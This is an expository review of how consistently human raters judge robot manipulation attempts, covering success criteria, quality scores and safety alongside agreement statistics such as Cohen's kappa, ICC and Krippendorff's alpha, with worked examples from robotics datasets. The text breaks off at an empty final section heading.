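# Do people agree on what counts as poor execution by a robot?

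## What people judge in a robot's performance, and how agreement is measured

Robot manipulation is the branch of robotics concerned with grasping, moving and assembling objects. To test a robot, engineers give it an instruction, let it try, and judge the result. Each attempt is an *execution* (papers also say rollout or episode), and the learned program that turns what the robot senses into movements is its *policy*. A simulator can check the outcome automatically because it tracks the position of every object, but on a physical robot a person, called a *rater*, usually judges the outcome, either in person or on video. Researchers use raters' verdicts to rank policies, to choose which recordings to train on, and to build models that score robots in place of people. The reliability of these uses depends in part on whether different raters would reach the same verdict on the same execution.

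### Completion, quality and safety

*RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 2,300 robot videos with quality labels, includes an attempt in which a robot arm has to put three rings in place. The arm drops the third ring onto the table, then picks it up and places it. *RoboGrade* records this as a completed task with one minor harm (the drop) and one retry. The attempt gets full marks for finishing, then loses half a point for the drop and half a point for the second grasp, which leaves a score of 4 out of 5.

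A robot that puts three rings in place satisfies someone who wanted only that, but may not satisfy someone who imagines it holding a wine glass. Whether an execution was poor depends on at least three things: task completion, execution quality and safety. *Task completion* is whether the robot reached the goal in the instruction. *Execution quality* is how well it carried out the task, including smoothness, speed, precision, retries and collisions. Safety has two forms. A *harmful event* is an unintended consequence during the execution, such as a drop, a spill, a collision or damage, which a camera can in principle record. *Perceived safety* is how safe a person feels with or near the robot, which someone has to ask them about. The two forms can occur separately, since a robot can unnerve a bystander without touching anything, or crack a plate in front of someone who feels at ease.

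The three overlap, since the dropped ring is a harmful event and also lowers the quality of the execution. Existing datasets classify such cases differently. Navasardyan and colleagues gathered their videos from 23 sources. The labels they took from one of these, an assembly dataset named REBOOT, group executions that recover from an error with the failures. In another, AgiBot World 2026, an execution can be labeled an error because of a drop, even if the robot then finishes the job. The ring episode could therefore be a success with a blemish in one dataset and a failure in another, even if everyone agreed on what happened. Such cases are not rare. In *RoboGrade*, 38.9% of the successful executions contain a harmful event, a retry or both, according to labels that an AI model drafted and people partly reviewed.

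Even the yes/no question of whether a robot succeeded can overlap with the others. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The ice went in. The robot then hesitated, moved the cup about above the table for a few seconds, put it down and tipped it over. Two of the three called this a failure and the third a success. Presumably they agreed that the ice was in the sink but differed over whether the cup was part of the task. Kress-Gazit and colleagues propose writing a success criterion in advance that mentions the cup.

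### Ways of asking, and who answers

Researchers can ask raters for a yes/no label, a graded score, or a choice between two executions. Yes/no labels are the most common. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a test suite that runs on a farm of low-cost robot arms, compares seven benchmarks for physical robots, including itself. Five use some form of success-or-failure label, which a trained classifier assigns in two of them. RoboArena collects preferences, and operators in *ArmnetBench v0.1* give one of three grades.

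Each format loses some information. A yes/no label can't distinguish the ring episode from a flawless run. A graded score can, but only if raters agree on what each score means, and one rater's 4 may be another's 3. A choice between two executions needs no shared scale, which is much of its appeal, but it doesn't show whether the chosen one was any good. Recovering scores from many such choices also requires a model, usually Bradley–Terry, in which an execution's chance of being chosen depends on the difference between the two scores.

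A graded scale can have a *rubric*, which is a set of written criteria for each label or score. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) uses a typical one to study robots whose policies take in camera images and a written instruction. Two engineers sorted successful executions into high, medium and low quality, using definitions that the researchers and robotics experts had agreed on before the runs. For picking up an object, "high" meant going straight to it and lifting it without hesitation or a drop. "Medium" allowed some hesitation or one drop, with the grasp succeeding on the first or second try. "Low" meant a long delay, several drops or repeated failed attempts. The ring episode would be rated medium under this rubric.

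Engineers like these know what the machine can do and what a near miss looks like. Trained annotators know the rubric and have usually practised using it. Crowd workers, recruited online and paid by the task, are cheap and numerous, but they see only the video and its instructions. Only the person who works with the robot, or takes the cup from its gripper, can report first-hand how safe that felt. There is no reason to expect raters from these different groups to agree as well as two engineers from one laboratory do, so readers can make little of an agreement figure until they know who the raters were and what they saw.

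Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the designer of a behaviour write the criteria and somebody else apply them, because a second reader finds the ambiguous wording. They also recommend that the evaluator not know which policy is running, and that the same person or group do all the evaluations, for consistency. That last recommendation is sensible for comparing two policies, but when a single evaluator scores everything, there is no evidence of how anyone else would have scored it.

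### Agreement on labels

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of executions that two raters label the same way. Raters can often agree even when they label at random. If two raters each pass nine executions in ten at random, both will pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both will fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, makes the same calculation for diagnoses of depression to argue against reporting percentages alone.

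*Cohen's kappa* removes the part of the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how far the raters' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected from guessing, and a negative value means less agreement than guessing would give. The chance term is calculated by multiplying the two raters' rates for each label and adding the products, as in the 82% above.

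The correction can make a large difference. For example, two hypothetical raters could agree on 88 of 100 executions whether each calls 90 of them successful or each calls 50 successful.

| Successes per rater | Both say success | Both say failure | They differ | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 84 | 4 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 50 of 100 | 44 | 44 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

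The raters differ on twelve executions in each version, yet kappa more than doubles. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains that high raw agreement with a low kappa is commonly called the *kappa paradox*. It looks less paradoxical when one counts the failures. In the first version, at least one rater saw a failure in sixteen executions, and both saw one in only four of those. If the labels are meant to find failures, these raters are not doing well, which is not apparent from their 88% raw agreement.

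The same thing happens with real data. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) analysed the judgements of two veterinary eye specialists who examined 60 dogs and decided, in effect, whether each was fit to breed. For the left eyes, the specialists agreed on 53 of the 60 dogs (88%), but kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, while keeping the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. They also computed agreement separately for each answer, which was 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no". These separate figures are perhaps the most useful thing to report beside kappa. In the lopsided robot example, they are 93% for success and 40% for failure.

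Lopsided labels don't always lower kappa. About nine in ten of the same dogs' right eyes also passed, but the specialists differed on only one eye and kappa was 0.91. When a sample contains few failures, kappa depends on a handful of cases, and it is unstable in small samples. One proposed fix, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, is twice the observed agreement minus one. It is 0.76 in both versions of the robot example because it ignores how common failures are, which makes it raw agreement on a different scale. Kowalska and colleagues recommend using such figures alongside kappa, not instead of it.

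*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to many raters, even when a different set of raters judges each execution. Chance agreement also matters when raters choose between two executions. If they must pick one, two raters choosing at random agree half the time. If they can also call a tie and use all three answers equally often, chance agreement is one third, so an 80% agreement rate is further above chance.

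Papers often describe these numbers in words. The best-known scale comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which calls kappa values of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch offered the scale to help discuss one example, two neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis, and called its divisions "clearly arbitrary". Other scales name the same ranges differently. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* compares their scale with that of the statistician Douglas Altman, who calls 0.18 "poor" rather than "slight" and 0.85 "very good" rather than "almost perfect". The content analyst Klaus Krippendorff is stricter. According to Hallgren, he recommends discounting conclusions below 0.67, drawing tentative ones up to 0.80 and drawing firm ones only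 above that, so he would discount a kappa of 0.65 that Landis and Koch would call substantial. None of these thresholds comes from robotics, or from any calculation of how much disagreement a given use can tolerate. Labels that are good enough for ranking two very different policies may be useless for spotting rare collisions.

### Agreement on scores and orderings

Plain kappa treats every mismatch alike, so on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 counts as heavily as a 1 against a 5. A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. *Krippendorff's alpha* does so too, takes any number of raters, and copes well with gaps in the data, which suits a study in which each crowd worker scores only a few videos. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement instead of agreement:

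alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For graded scores, the version of alpha in *krippendorffsalpha*, an article on a package for the statistical language R, measures disagreement by squared differences. Observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two scores for the same execution. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two scores across all executions. If observed disagreement is 0.5 and expected disagreement is 2, alpha is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

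The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the executions rather than differences between the raters. At an ICC of 0.80, a fifth of the variation comes from the raters. There are several versions of the ICC, and choosing one involves two decisions that change the value a good deal.

Measures of agreement differ in whether they count one rater being harsher than another as disagreement. Suppose that one rater uses the lower half of a scale and another the upper half, but both rank the executions in the same order. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for *absolute agreement* will be low, and the ICC for *consistency* will be high. A researcher who wants to apply a fixed pass mark needs the ICC for absolute agreement.

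The other is whether the figure describes one rater or the average of several. Averaging cancels individual slips, and the Spearman–Brown formula, which Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, use to compare studies of grant reviewing, tells how fast. If one rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r = 0.5, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.75, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.91. Averaged scores can therefore be reliable even when each rater's own scores are not. An averaged ICC of 0.91 is a fair measure for a benchmark that uses the mean of ten people's scores, but the single-rater ICC is the relevant one for a training set in which one person labels each video. When a paper reports only "ICC = 0.91", readers can't tell which of the two it means.

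Spearman's *rank correlation* compares the order in which two raters rank the executions, ignoring the scores themselves. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. Swapping two neighbours in a list of five lowers it from 1 to 0.9. Because it ignores severity, a rater who scores every execution far below passing can correlate perfectly with one who scores them all highly. Researchers in this field mainly use it to compare a computed score with a human ordering, since the two have no common scale.

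### When the executions are much alike

All the chance-corrected measures share a property that catches readers out. They fall when the executions resemble one another, even if the raters are exactly as careful as before. The reason is visible in the ratio behind the ICC:

reliability = variation between executions / (variation between executions + rater error)

If a batch ranges from complete failures to perfect runs, the executions might contribute a variance of 4 and the raters' errors a variance of 1, giving a reliability of 4/5, or 0.80. If the batch includes only the good runs and the variance between executions shrinks to 1, reliability falls to 0.50, even though the raters' errors are the same size. The lopsided kappa example shows the same effect with yes/no ratings, because outcomes vary little in a sample with 90% successes.

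In *Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), fifteen raters scored 105 simulated robot executions from 1 (failure) to 5 (perfect). They had a task description and quality criteria but did not know which policy was running. The single-rater ICC was 0.82 for all 105 executions and 0.58 for the 81 successes. The ICCs for the average of the fifteen raters, 0.99 and 0.95, follow from these by the Spearman–Brown formula. Genua and colleagues infer that individual raters find it harder to judge quality among successes. That may be true, but the ICC would drop by the same amount with no change in the raters' errors if the successes had about 30% of the variance of the full set. This is plausible because the other 24 executions are failures at the bottom of the scale.

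Grant review shows how large this effect can be. A study of 25 research proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had already funded estimated the reliability of reviewers' scores at zero, and later writers cited it as evidence that grant review is arbitrary. Erosheva and colleagues found reliability above 0.6 in scores for the full range of submissions to the same agency and to another. When they kept only the top proposals, estimates of zero became quite likely. They recommend against computing reliability on such subsets.

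That advice seems too strong for robots. It holds if the question is whether raters are any good in general. But someone picking the best hundred out of a thousand *successful* recordings is using ratings within the narrow range, so the low figure is the realistic forecast of how well the selection will work. If one paper reports higher reliability for a mixed batch than another reports among successes, that doesn't show that the first team had better raters.

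### Agreement and correctness

High agreement shows that raters are interchangeable, but they can still all be wrong. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* compares this to a bathroom scale, which can give the same reading every time and still be five pounds off. Raters can share a mistake, particularly if they all watch through one badly placed camera.

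People who rate robots sometimes miss errors. Navasardyan and colleagues reviewed cases in which annotators' choices conflicted with the computed score, and found that the annotators had sometimes overlooked a brief retry or harmful event. If two people overlook the same slip, measured agreement goes up. Genua and colleagues found a similar problem in 360 demonstrations, which are recordings of a person steering the robot by remote control for it to learn from. All had passed visual inspection as successful, but a check of the objects' final positions rejected thirteen because a cube was out of line with the one beneath it or a can was against the wall of its tray. Whether to trust the visual inspection or the measurement depends on how exact the placement had to be, and position estimates on real hardware also contain errors.

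Adding raters doesn't remove errors they share, because averaging cancels only the errors that people make independently. Bringing in experts helps more, although experts disagree too. Unofficial Google Data Science describes a measure called cross-replication reliability, which compares the labels of one group with those of another instead of comparing raters within a group. Crowd workers and engineers might each agree closely among themselves but differ as groups on what counts as a clean grasp. Measuring agreement within either group would not reveal that difference.

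The statistics above treat every difference between raters as error around a true score. That is reasonable for task completion with a well-written criterion, since the ring is either in place or it isn't. It is only partly reasonable for execution quality, because one rater may care more about speed and another about gentleness without either misreading the video. It hardly applies to perceived safety. If one person is uneasy when the arm swings past and another is not, both reports can be accurate, and their average describes neither person's experience.

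## Did the robot complete the task?

Two people usually agree on whether a robot completed its task when they apply the same written definition of success. Most disagreements arise when nobody has specified whether a goal still counts if the robot reached it and then undid it, how exact a placement has to be, or when the attempt is over.

### Two people, one definition

Few robotics papers report how often two people agreed on success when they independently labelled the same physical executions. The clearest figure comes from *RoboLineage* (2026), which describes a system for tracking the data behind a robot's policies. Two experts used the same rubric to label 500 executions of 25 tasks. They had the raw video and the robot's logs but could not see the system's labels. Before discussing their answers, they agreed on whether the robot had succeeded in 97.0% of the executions and disagreed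 on about 15.

Chance explains little of this agreement. The experts judged 306 of the 500 executions fit for training. If about that many were successes, two people guessing at the same rates would agree 53% of the time, and the experts' kappa would be about 0.94. *RoboLineage* reports a kappa of 0.86, but for agreement on all three of the outcome, the phase where the execution failed and the decision to use it for training. The experts agreed on the failure phase in 91.0% of cases, so it was apparently easier to see that the robot had failed than to identify the phase.

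Simulated executions give a similar result. For *PROVE*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,500 simulated executions of kitchen actions, such as closing a fridge or putting a mug under a coffee dispenser. A second annotator relabelled a random 1,000 of them and matched the first label on 95.4%. Since 58% of the full set were successes, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.91.

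In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at Toyota Research Institute evaluated policies that had learned from hundreds of tasks at once. Evaluators watched the robot and answered a list of yes/no questions about each execution. A separate group then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 physical executions and found a discrepancy of 2.31% in success and 6.25% across all the questions. If the 2.31% is the share of rechecked executions whose success label differed, it amounts to about 17 out of 730. It would understate how often people disagree when judging independently if the second group could see the first group's answers.

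Other teams use a second annotator mainly to reach an agreed label. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), two annotators independently classified 90 moments from the work of three physical robots as success, failure or still in progress, then resolved disagreements by replaying the recordings and discussing them. In *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), a third person compared the work of two annotators, who had agreed 92.5% of the time. That figure doesn't measure agreement on completion alone, because their annotations covered the type of failure as well as its outcome.

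All these percentages depend on how many of the executions were borderline. It is easy to label a robot that never touches the cup or one that sets it neatly on the shelf, so a test set full of such cases will produce high agreement. Two people labelling a policy that usually leaves the cup half over the edge would probably agree less than 97% of the time.

### Different definitions of success

The raters in these studies worked from a shared definition. Navasardyan and colleagues had none when they assembled *RoboGrade* from 23 sources that define success differently. Some sources count an execution as successful if it reaches the goal. Others require it to contain no anomaly or to score above a threshold set for the task. In *RoboArena* (2025), a project in which evaluators compare policies on physical robots, a goal can count as reached even if the robot later undoes it. The labels in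 ARMBench, a collection of videos of robots handling packages, identify defects such as a package coming open, which can occur whether or not the package arrives.

The choice of rule can change a success rate completely. Suppose a robot has three attempts at placing three rings:

| What happens | Goal reached at any time | Goal holds at the end | No anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot places all three cleanly | Success | Success | Success |
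| It drops the third ring, then picks it up and places it | Success | Success | Failure |
| It places all three, then knocks one off | Success | Failure | Failure |

The success rate is 100%, 67% or 33%, even if everyone who watches the videos agrees on every event in them.

Navasardyan and colleagues require a lasting goal state, such as a ring on its peg, to hold at the end of the video. Raters judge a momentary goal, such as pressing a button, when it happens. This rule explains some of their disagreements with *RoboArena* evaluators, who could credit a robot for lifting an object that it then dropped. By contrast, *SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of robots that learn by trial and error, counts an execution as successful if the goal condition holds at any moment.

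Both rules have a precise form in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, use it to evaluate robots in simulators, where the position of every object is known. Each requirement has a *robustness score*, which is positive when the robot satisfies the requirement and negative when it doesn't, and whose size is the margin. For "the block is at least 5 cm above the table", the score at any moment is the block's height minus 5. Two operators then extend the score over a stretch of time:

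once: the highest score in the stretch

historically: the lowest score in the stretch

If the robot lifts the block to 12 cm and then drops it, so that the block lies on the table for the last second, the highest score over the whole execution is 12 − 5 = 7, and the robot succeeds under the any-moment rule. The lowest score over the last second is 0 − 5 = −5, so the robot fails under a rule that the block must stay up. Anyone writing the requirement in this notation has to choose a rule and specify the length of time it covers, but the notation doesn't determine which rule is right.

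How long the result is checked matters on physical robots because objects can keep moving after the robot has finished. A block can slide after the gripper lets go, and a drawer can rebound. The system in *RoboLineage* therefore waits for objects to settle before it records the final state. Even so, its automatic reviewer wrongly accepted a stack of cubes that looked stable in the last camera view, but one cube slid out of place afterwards.

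Someone also has to decide when an attempt is over. In the TRI LBM Team's physical tests the operator decided, while the simulator stopped every execution at a fixed time. On one task, turning a mug right side up, the policies did better on the physical robot than in simulation, the reverse of what the team expected. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the same physical executions, with the same goal, the success rate fell to a similarly low level.

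A cautious supervisor can also end an attempt. In *EndoRSI*, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested policies that steer a motorised endoscope into an opening, and counted every emergency stop as a failure. A person stopped all 16 attempts by one early policy, which typically lunged forward within a fifth of a second. People would agree on those labels, but in a milder case a nervous supervisor would record a failure where a calmer one might have let the robot finish.

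### Corrections to labels drafted by AI

*RoboGrade* also offers some evidence on how often completion labels need correcting. People reviewed the AI model's draft labels for 1,156 of the 2,301 executions. They looked at 756 of these because something had raised a flag: the model had marked a label as uncertain, a label contradicted the source dataset, or the verdict on completion contradicted the checklist of steps. The share of first labels that survived the review was:

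| Label | First and final labels matched |
|---|---|
| Task completion | 73.2% |
| Severity of harm | 82.4% |
| Number of retries | 89.4% |
| Whether the robot could still have finished (failures only) | 90.8% |

Completion labels needed the most corrections, although completion is supposed to be the easy judgement. The table doesn't show that, in ordinary executions, completion is harder to judge than harm, because the flags were bound to pick out executions with doubtful completion labels. One flag marked conflicts over completion itself, and another marked conflicts with sources that define success differently.

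The reviewers also checked 400 randomly chosen unflagged executions and changed nothing in 90% of them. If the remaining 1,145 unflagged executions are similar, about 115 have at least one label that a reviewer would change, though not necessarily the completion label.

These figures all compare a draft with its corrected version, so they don't measure independent agreement between people. The reviewers could see the AI model's labels, and people may accept a plausible answer that they would not have reached alone. The 97.0% in *RoboLineage*, by contrast, compares two people who labeled from scratch.

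### What people miss and what automatic checks miss

Genua and colleagues collected demonstrations in which people steered a robot arm through 180 attempts at stacking one cube on another and 180 at placing a can in a tray. All 360 attempts passed visual inspection, but five of the stacks (2.8%) and eight of the can placements (4.4%) then failed a geometric check of the objects' final positions.

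The results of the inspection and the check therefore matched for 97.2% of the stacks and 95.6% of the cans, similar to the agreement between two experts in the studies above. But kappa is zero for both tasks, because the visual label was "success" every time and the agreement is exactly what chance would produce. Inspecting these recordings didn't help distinguish the precise placements from the imprecise ones. The comparison also includes only executions that people had passed, so it can't show how often people reject a placement that the check would accept.

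Automatic checks make worse mistakes when their success criterion is incomplete. Lyu and colleagues compared their human labels with the success checks built into RoboCasa365, the simulated kitchen they used, and the two agreed on only 69.09% of executions. The simulator counted one execution as a success even though the mug was lying on its side, because the mug was near the coffee dispenser and the gripper had let go. It also passed a robot that had turned a stove knob up when told to lower the heat, because the knob was still within the "low" range, and another that left a blender lid touching the blender without covering the opening.

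These errors occur because whoever wrote the check did not specify that a mug should stand upright, which a person would assume without being told. Measurement is not the cause, since the simulator records exactly where the mug is. People are good at filling in what an instruction leaves out, which is why their labels serve as the standard here. But they can fill it in differently, as the three researchers did when they disagreed about the ice-pouring robot.

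### Writing the criterion down

A written criterion removes some of this guesswork. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) uses measurable criteria for its tests on physical robots. A drawer counts as open if the robot has pulled it out at least 1.5 cm. A toy eggplant must be fully inside the sink or basket at the end of the attempt, and a cloth must be folded at least a quarter of the way along its diagonal. Two raters using these criteria don't have to decide for themselves what "open" means, so they can disagree only about close cases, such as a drawer that looks about 1.5 cm out.

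The threshold for success is partly arbitrary, and moving it changes the success rate. Mensah and Kress-Gazit point out that a benchmark's threshold can favour one policy over another just because the two carry out the task differently. One remedy is to report success rates at two thresholds. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a robot arm moves a chess king from square to square. The evaluator records a success if the king is standing, the gripper has released it and its centre is inside the target square. For a "strict success", its whole base must be inside the square. Readers who care about precise placement can use the strict rate, and evaluators don't have to agree on whether a king that overlaps the edge of the square is good enough.

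The evidence that written criteria make people agree more is mostly indirect. *RoboLineage* describes something close to an experiment, but with an AI reviewer instead of human raters. Rewording a task's goal changed the reviewer's labels little, but vague or wrong success criteria made the labels worse and meant that more executions went to people for checking. Human raters may cope better with a vague criterion because they can fill in the gaps, but two raters may fill them in differently.

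Checklists divide a task into steps that a rater can observe. The TRI LBM Team asks, for example, whether the robot grasped the apple and whether it dropped it, and scores partial progress by the share of steps achieved. Kress-Gazit and colleagues show why this is useful with three policies for flipping and serving a pancake. The worst policy picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23 attempts, but it completed the task in only 4 because it had trouble lifting the pancake afterwards.

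A checklist lets a rater record that the robot almost completed the task, which may relieve the pressure to call a near miss a success. It also helps catch recording errors. The TRI LBM Team compared each recorded outcome with the one implied by the checklist answers and corrected the records of five executions. Navasardyan and colleagues used the same kind of conflict as one of their flags.

Longer checklists also leave more room for disagreement, as the 6.25% discrepancy across Toyota's questions suggests. Each step needs its own rule about whether the result must last. In *RoboGrade*, the robot gets credit for picking up an object even if it drops it later, but gets credit for placing it only if it is still in place at the end. *RoboArena* asks evaluators only for a rough estimate of partial success, which is quicker but leaves these decisions to each evaluator.

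### Who scores, and what they know

Evaluators who know which policy is running may give the benefit of the doubt to the one they hope will win. The TRI LBM Team prevented this by running the policies in random order from the same starting arrangement, without telling the evaluator which policy was running. This keeps doubtful calls from all favoring the same policy, though it doesn't make two raters more likely to agree. The team ran each policy 50 times per task in each set of conditions, so changing one label moved a success rate by two percentage points. If two policies were equally good, three generous calls for one and three harsh calls for the other would create a 12-point gap.

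Some laboratories avoid disagreement by assigning one scorer to each task. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), three people scored seven tasks, including folding shorts and making a sandwich, without knowing which policy was running. One person scored every attempt at a given task, so differences between scorers could not affect comparisons on that task. But a difference in scores between two tasks may only reflect one scorer being stricter than another. The scorers also wrote the rubric, although Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise separating the two roles. Because the scorers presumably knew what they had meant, they would not have noticed any ambiguity in the wording.

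A laboratory can keep one scorer per task and still measure agreement if a second person labels a random sample without seeing the first labels. The sample has to be fairly large. The two experts in *RoboLineage* disagreed 3% of the time, and at that rate 100 executions would contain about three disputed cases, too few to show which part of the criterion causes the disagreement.

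## Scores for how well the robot did it

Raters who agree that a robot finished its task may still disagree about how well it did so. Their scores match closely when they score failures and successes together, but the evidence is mixed for successes alone. Fifteen people who watched simulated robots agreed much less once the failures were left out, while two engineers who watched other simulated robots agreed on successes almost as well as experts do on a mix of successes and failures. The engineers had a rubric that let them count mistakes, and the executions they scored may have varied more in quality. Both could have helped them agree, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show how much each mattered.

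### Ten experts who knew the outcome

In *Eval-Actions*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) recorded physical robot arms doing many tasks, such as stacking bowls, tidying a medicine box and handing over a plate. People steered the arms in some recordings, and learned policies controlled them in others. Ten experts independently scored more than 6,000 of these executions from 1 to 10, and 37.4% of the executions were failures. The experts saw the video, the task description and the outcome, but not the name of the policy. Their rubric covered task completion, smoothness, visible collisions or drops, and efficiency. In doubtful cases they considered completion first and then adjusted the score for the other criteria.

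The ICC was 0.88 for a single expert and 0.99 for the average of all ten. Each expert's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the combined scores of the other nine. Two individual experts would agree slightly less, because one expert's scores contain more error than an average of nine. If the experts' errors were independent, the correlation between any two of them would be roughly 0.85.

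Because the experts knew the outcome, they had no chance to disagree about completion. They could have reached a high ICC just by giving every failure a low score and every success a high one. Another of Liu and colleagues' results suggests that they didn't. The rank correlation between the average expert score and the plain success-or-failure label was only 0.53. A two-valued label can't correlate perfectly with a ten-point score, because it leaves so many ties. If a share f of the executions are failures, and every failure scores below every success, the correlation is

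√(3f(1 − f))

which is about 0.84 when f is 0.374. A figure of 0.53 means that many failures outscored some of the successes. Presumably a smooth attempt that narrowly missed could beat a success that took several clumsy tries.

The outcome therefore accounts for only about 28% of the variation in the experts' ranking (0.53 squared). If the same is true of their scores, and if successes vary about as much as failures, a single expert's ICC would still be about 0.84 among the successes alone. This rough estimate suggests that experts could still largely agree on quality when the failures are removed.

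### Fifteen raters and two engineers on successes alone

Agreement among Genua and colleagues' fifteen raters fell steeply when failures were excluded. The single-rater ICC was 0.82 for all 105 simulated executions but 0.58 for the 81 successes, and Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scores fell from 0.76 to 0.52. The executions came from three policies and seven tabletop tasks, such as inserting a peg, plugging in a charger and closing a drawer. For each policy and task, Genua and colleagues randomly picked four successes and one failure when the policy had enough of each. They therefore largely set the share of failures, which the overall ICC depends on.

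In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues had the two engineers rate 908 simulated executions, all of which had passed an automatic success check. One engineer had a master's degree in robotics and two years of experience after it, and the other had 13 years of experience. They watched each video alongside its instruction and rated it high, medium or low quality, using the rubric, which defined these levels separately for each of four tasks. To limit fatigue, they spread the work over 15 days and labelled at most 160 executions in a session. A third expert settled their disagreements.

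Valle and colleagues report "an agreement degree of 85%" and call it a Cohen's kappa, but it isn't clear that it is one. Kappa is usually written as a decimal, and percentages are usually used for raw agreement. But they also describe the result as "almost perfect", which is Landis and Koch's term for a kappa above 0.80.

The final labels show how much this matters. There were 404 high, 197 medium and 307 low, or 44%, 22% and 34%. If each engineer used the three levels at about those rates, they would agree by chance on 0.44² + 0.22² + 0.34², or about 36%, of the executions. Each reading of the 85% then implies a value for the other statistic:

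| What the 85% is | Raw agreement | Kappa | Executions in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 90% | 0.85 | about 87 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 0.77 | about 136 |

The engineers agreed well on either reading. Without their separate labels, there is no way to tell which is right.

### Why the two results on successes differ

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect agreement:

| Study | Executions | Raters | Scale | Agreement |
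|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | More than 6,000 physical, 37% failures | Ten experts | 1 to 10 | Single-rater ICC 0.88 |
| Genua and colleagues | 105 simulated, 23% failures | Fifteen raters | 1 to 5 | Single-rater ICC 0.82 |
| Genua and colleagues | The 81 successes among these | The same fifteen | 1 to 5 | Single-rater ICC 0.58 |
| Valle and colleagues | 908 simulated successes | Two engineers | Three levels | Kappa 0.77 or 0.85 |

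The choice of statistic doesn't explain the gap between the engineers and the fifteen raters. Plain kappa, unlike the ICC, counts near misses as full disagreements, but the engineers' figure can be converted roughly to the ICC's terms by numbering the levels 1 to 3 and calculating alpha with squared differences. If the engineers were always one level apart when they disagreed, alpha would be 0.90 on the lower reading of the 85% and 0.94 on the higher. If one said "high" and the other "low" every time, it would be 0.61 or 0.75. Even the lowest of these is above the fifteen raters' 0.58 and 0.52, and most real disagreements were probably between neighbouring levels.

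The number of levels on the scale probably doesn't explain how well raters agree either. A three-level scale hides small differences of opinion, but it also discards real differences between executions, so it doesn't reliably raise chance-corrected agreement. Liu and colleagues' experts used ten levels and still agreed well.

A wider range of quality could explain much of the difference in agreement between the two studies. The policies that Valle and colleagues tested were weak, with success rates from 1% to 38% depending on the policy and task, and some of their successes looked like luck. A third of the successes were of low quality, which could mean repeated drops, major collisions or an object left in an unstable position. Raters can agree more easily about such executions than about 81 successes that are all fairly competent. If the fifteen raters' errors stayed the same size, the variance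 in quality among the successes would have to be about four times as large to raise their ICC from 0.58 to 0.85. The typical distance between executions on the scale would then roughly double, which seems possible. Checking this explanation would require the individual scores from both studies.

The rubric is another plausible cause. For moving one object near another, Valle and colleagues allowed a medium-quality execution at most one collision, one drop and two grasping attempts. Two people who see a can fall twice can give the execution the same label even if their tastes differ. The rubric also had more subjective terms, such as "smooth and confident motion", but the engineers could often choose a label by counting these events. Genua and colleagues also gave their raters quality criteria, but many of their successful executions differed by small misalignments that are hard to see on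 video.

Expertise may have improved agreement. Both of the studies with consistently high agreement used experts, while Genua and colleagues don't describe their raters' background. But when failures were included, the fifteen raters agreed nearly as well as the ten experts. From the fifteen raters' ICC of 0.82, one can estimate that each rater's scores would correlate about 0.90 with the average of the other fourteen, compared with 0.91 for the experts. This suggests that the fifteen were not careless, although the comparison is limited because failures are easy to spot and the experts already knew the outcome.

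The number of raters also affects how far the results can be trusted. The ICC for fifteen people reflects all 105 pairs among them, whereas two engineers form only one pair, and those two may happen to be unusually like-minded.

The published data make the statistic and the number of levels unlikely explanations. They can't separate the effects of range, rubric, training and expertise, because the engineers had, or may have had, an advantage in each. To separate them, researchers could ask engineers to score the 81 successes with a rubric based on counting, and ask untrained people to label some of the 908 with and without the written definitions.

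### What raters reward in different tasks

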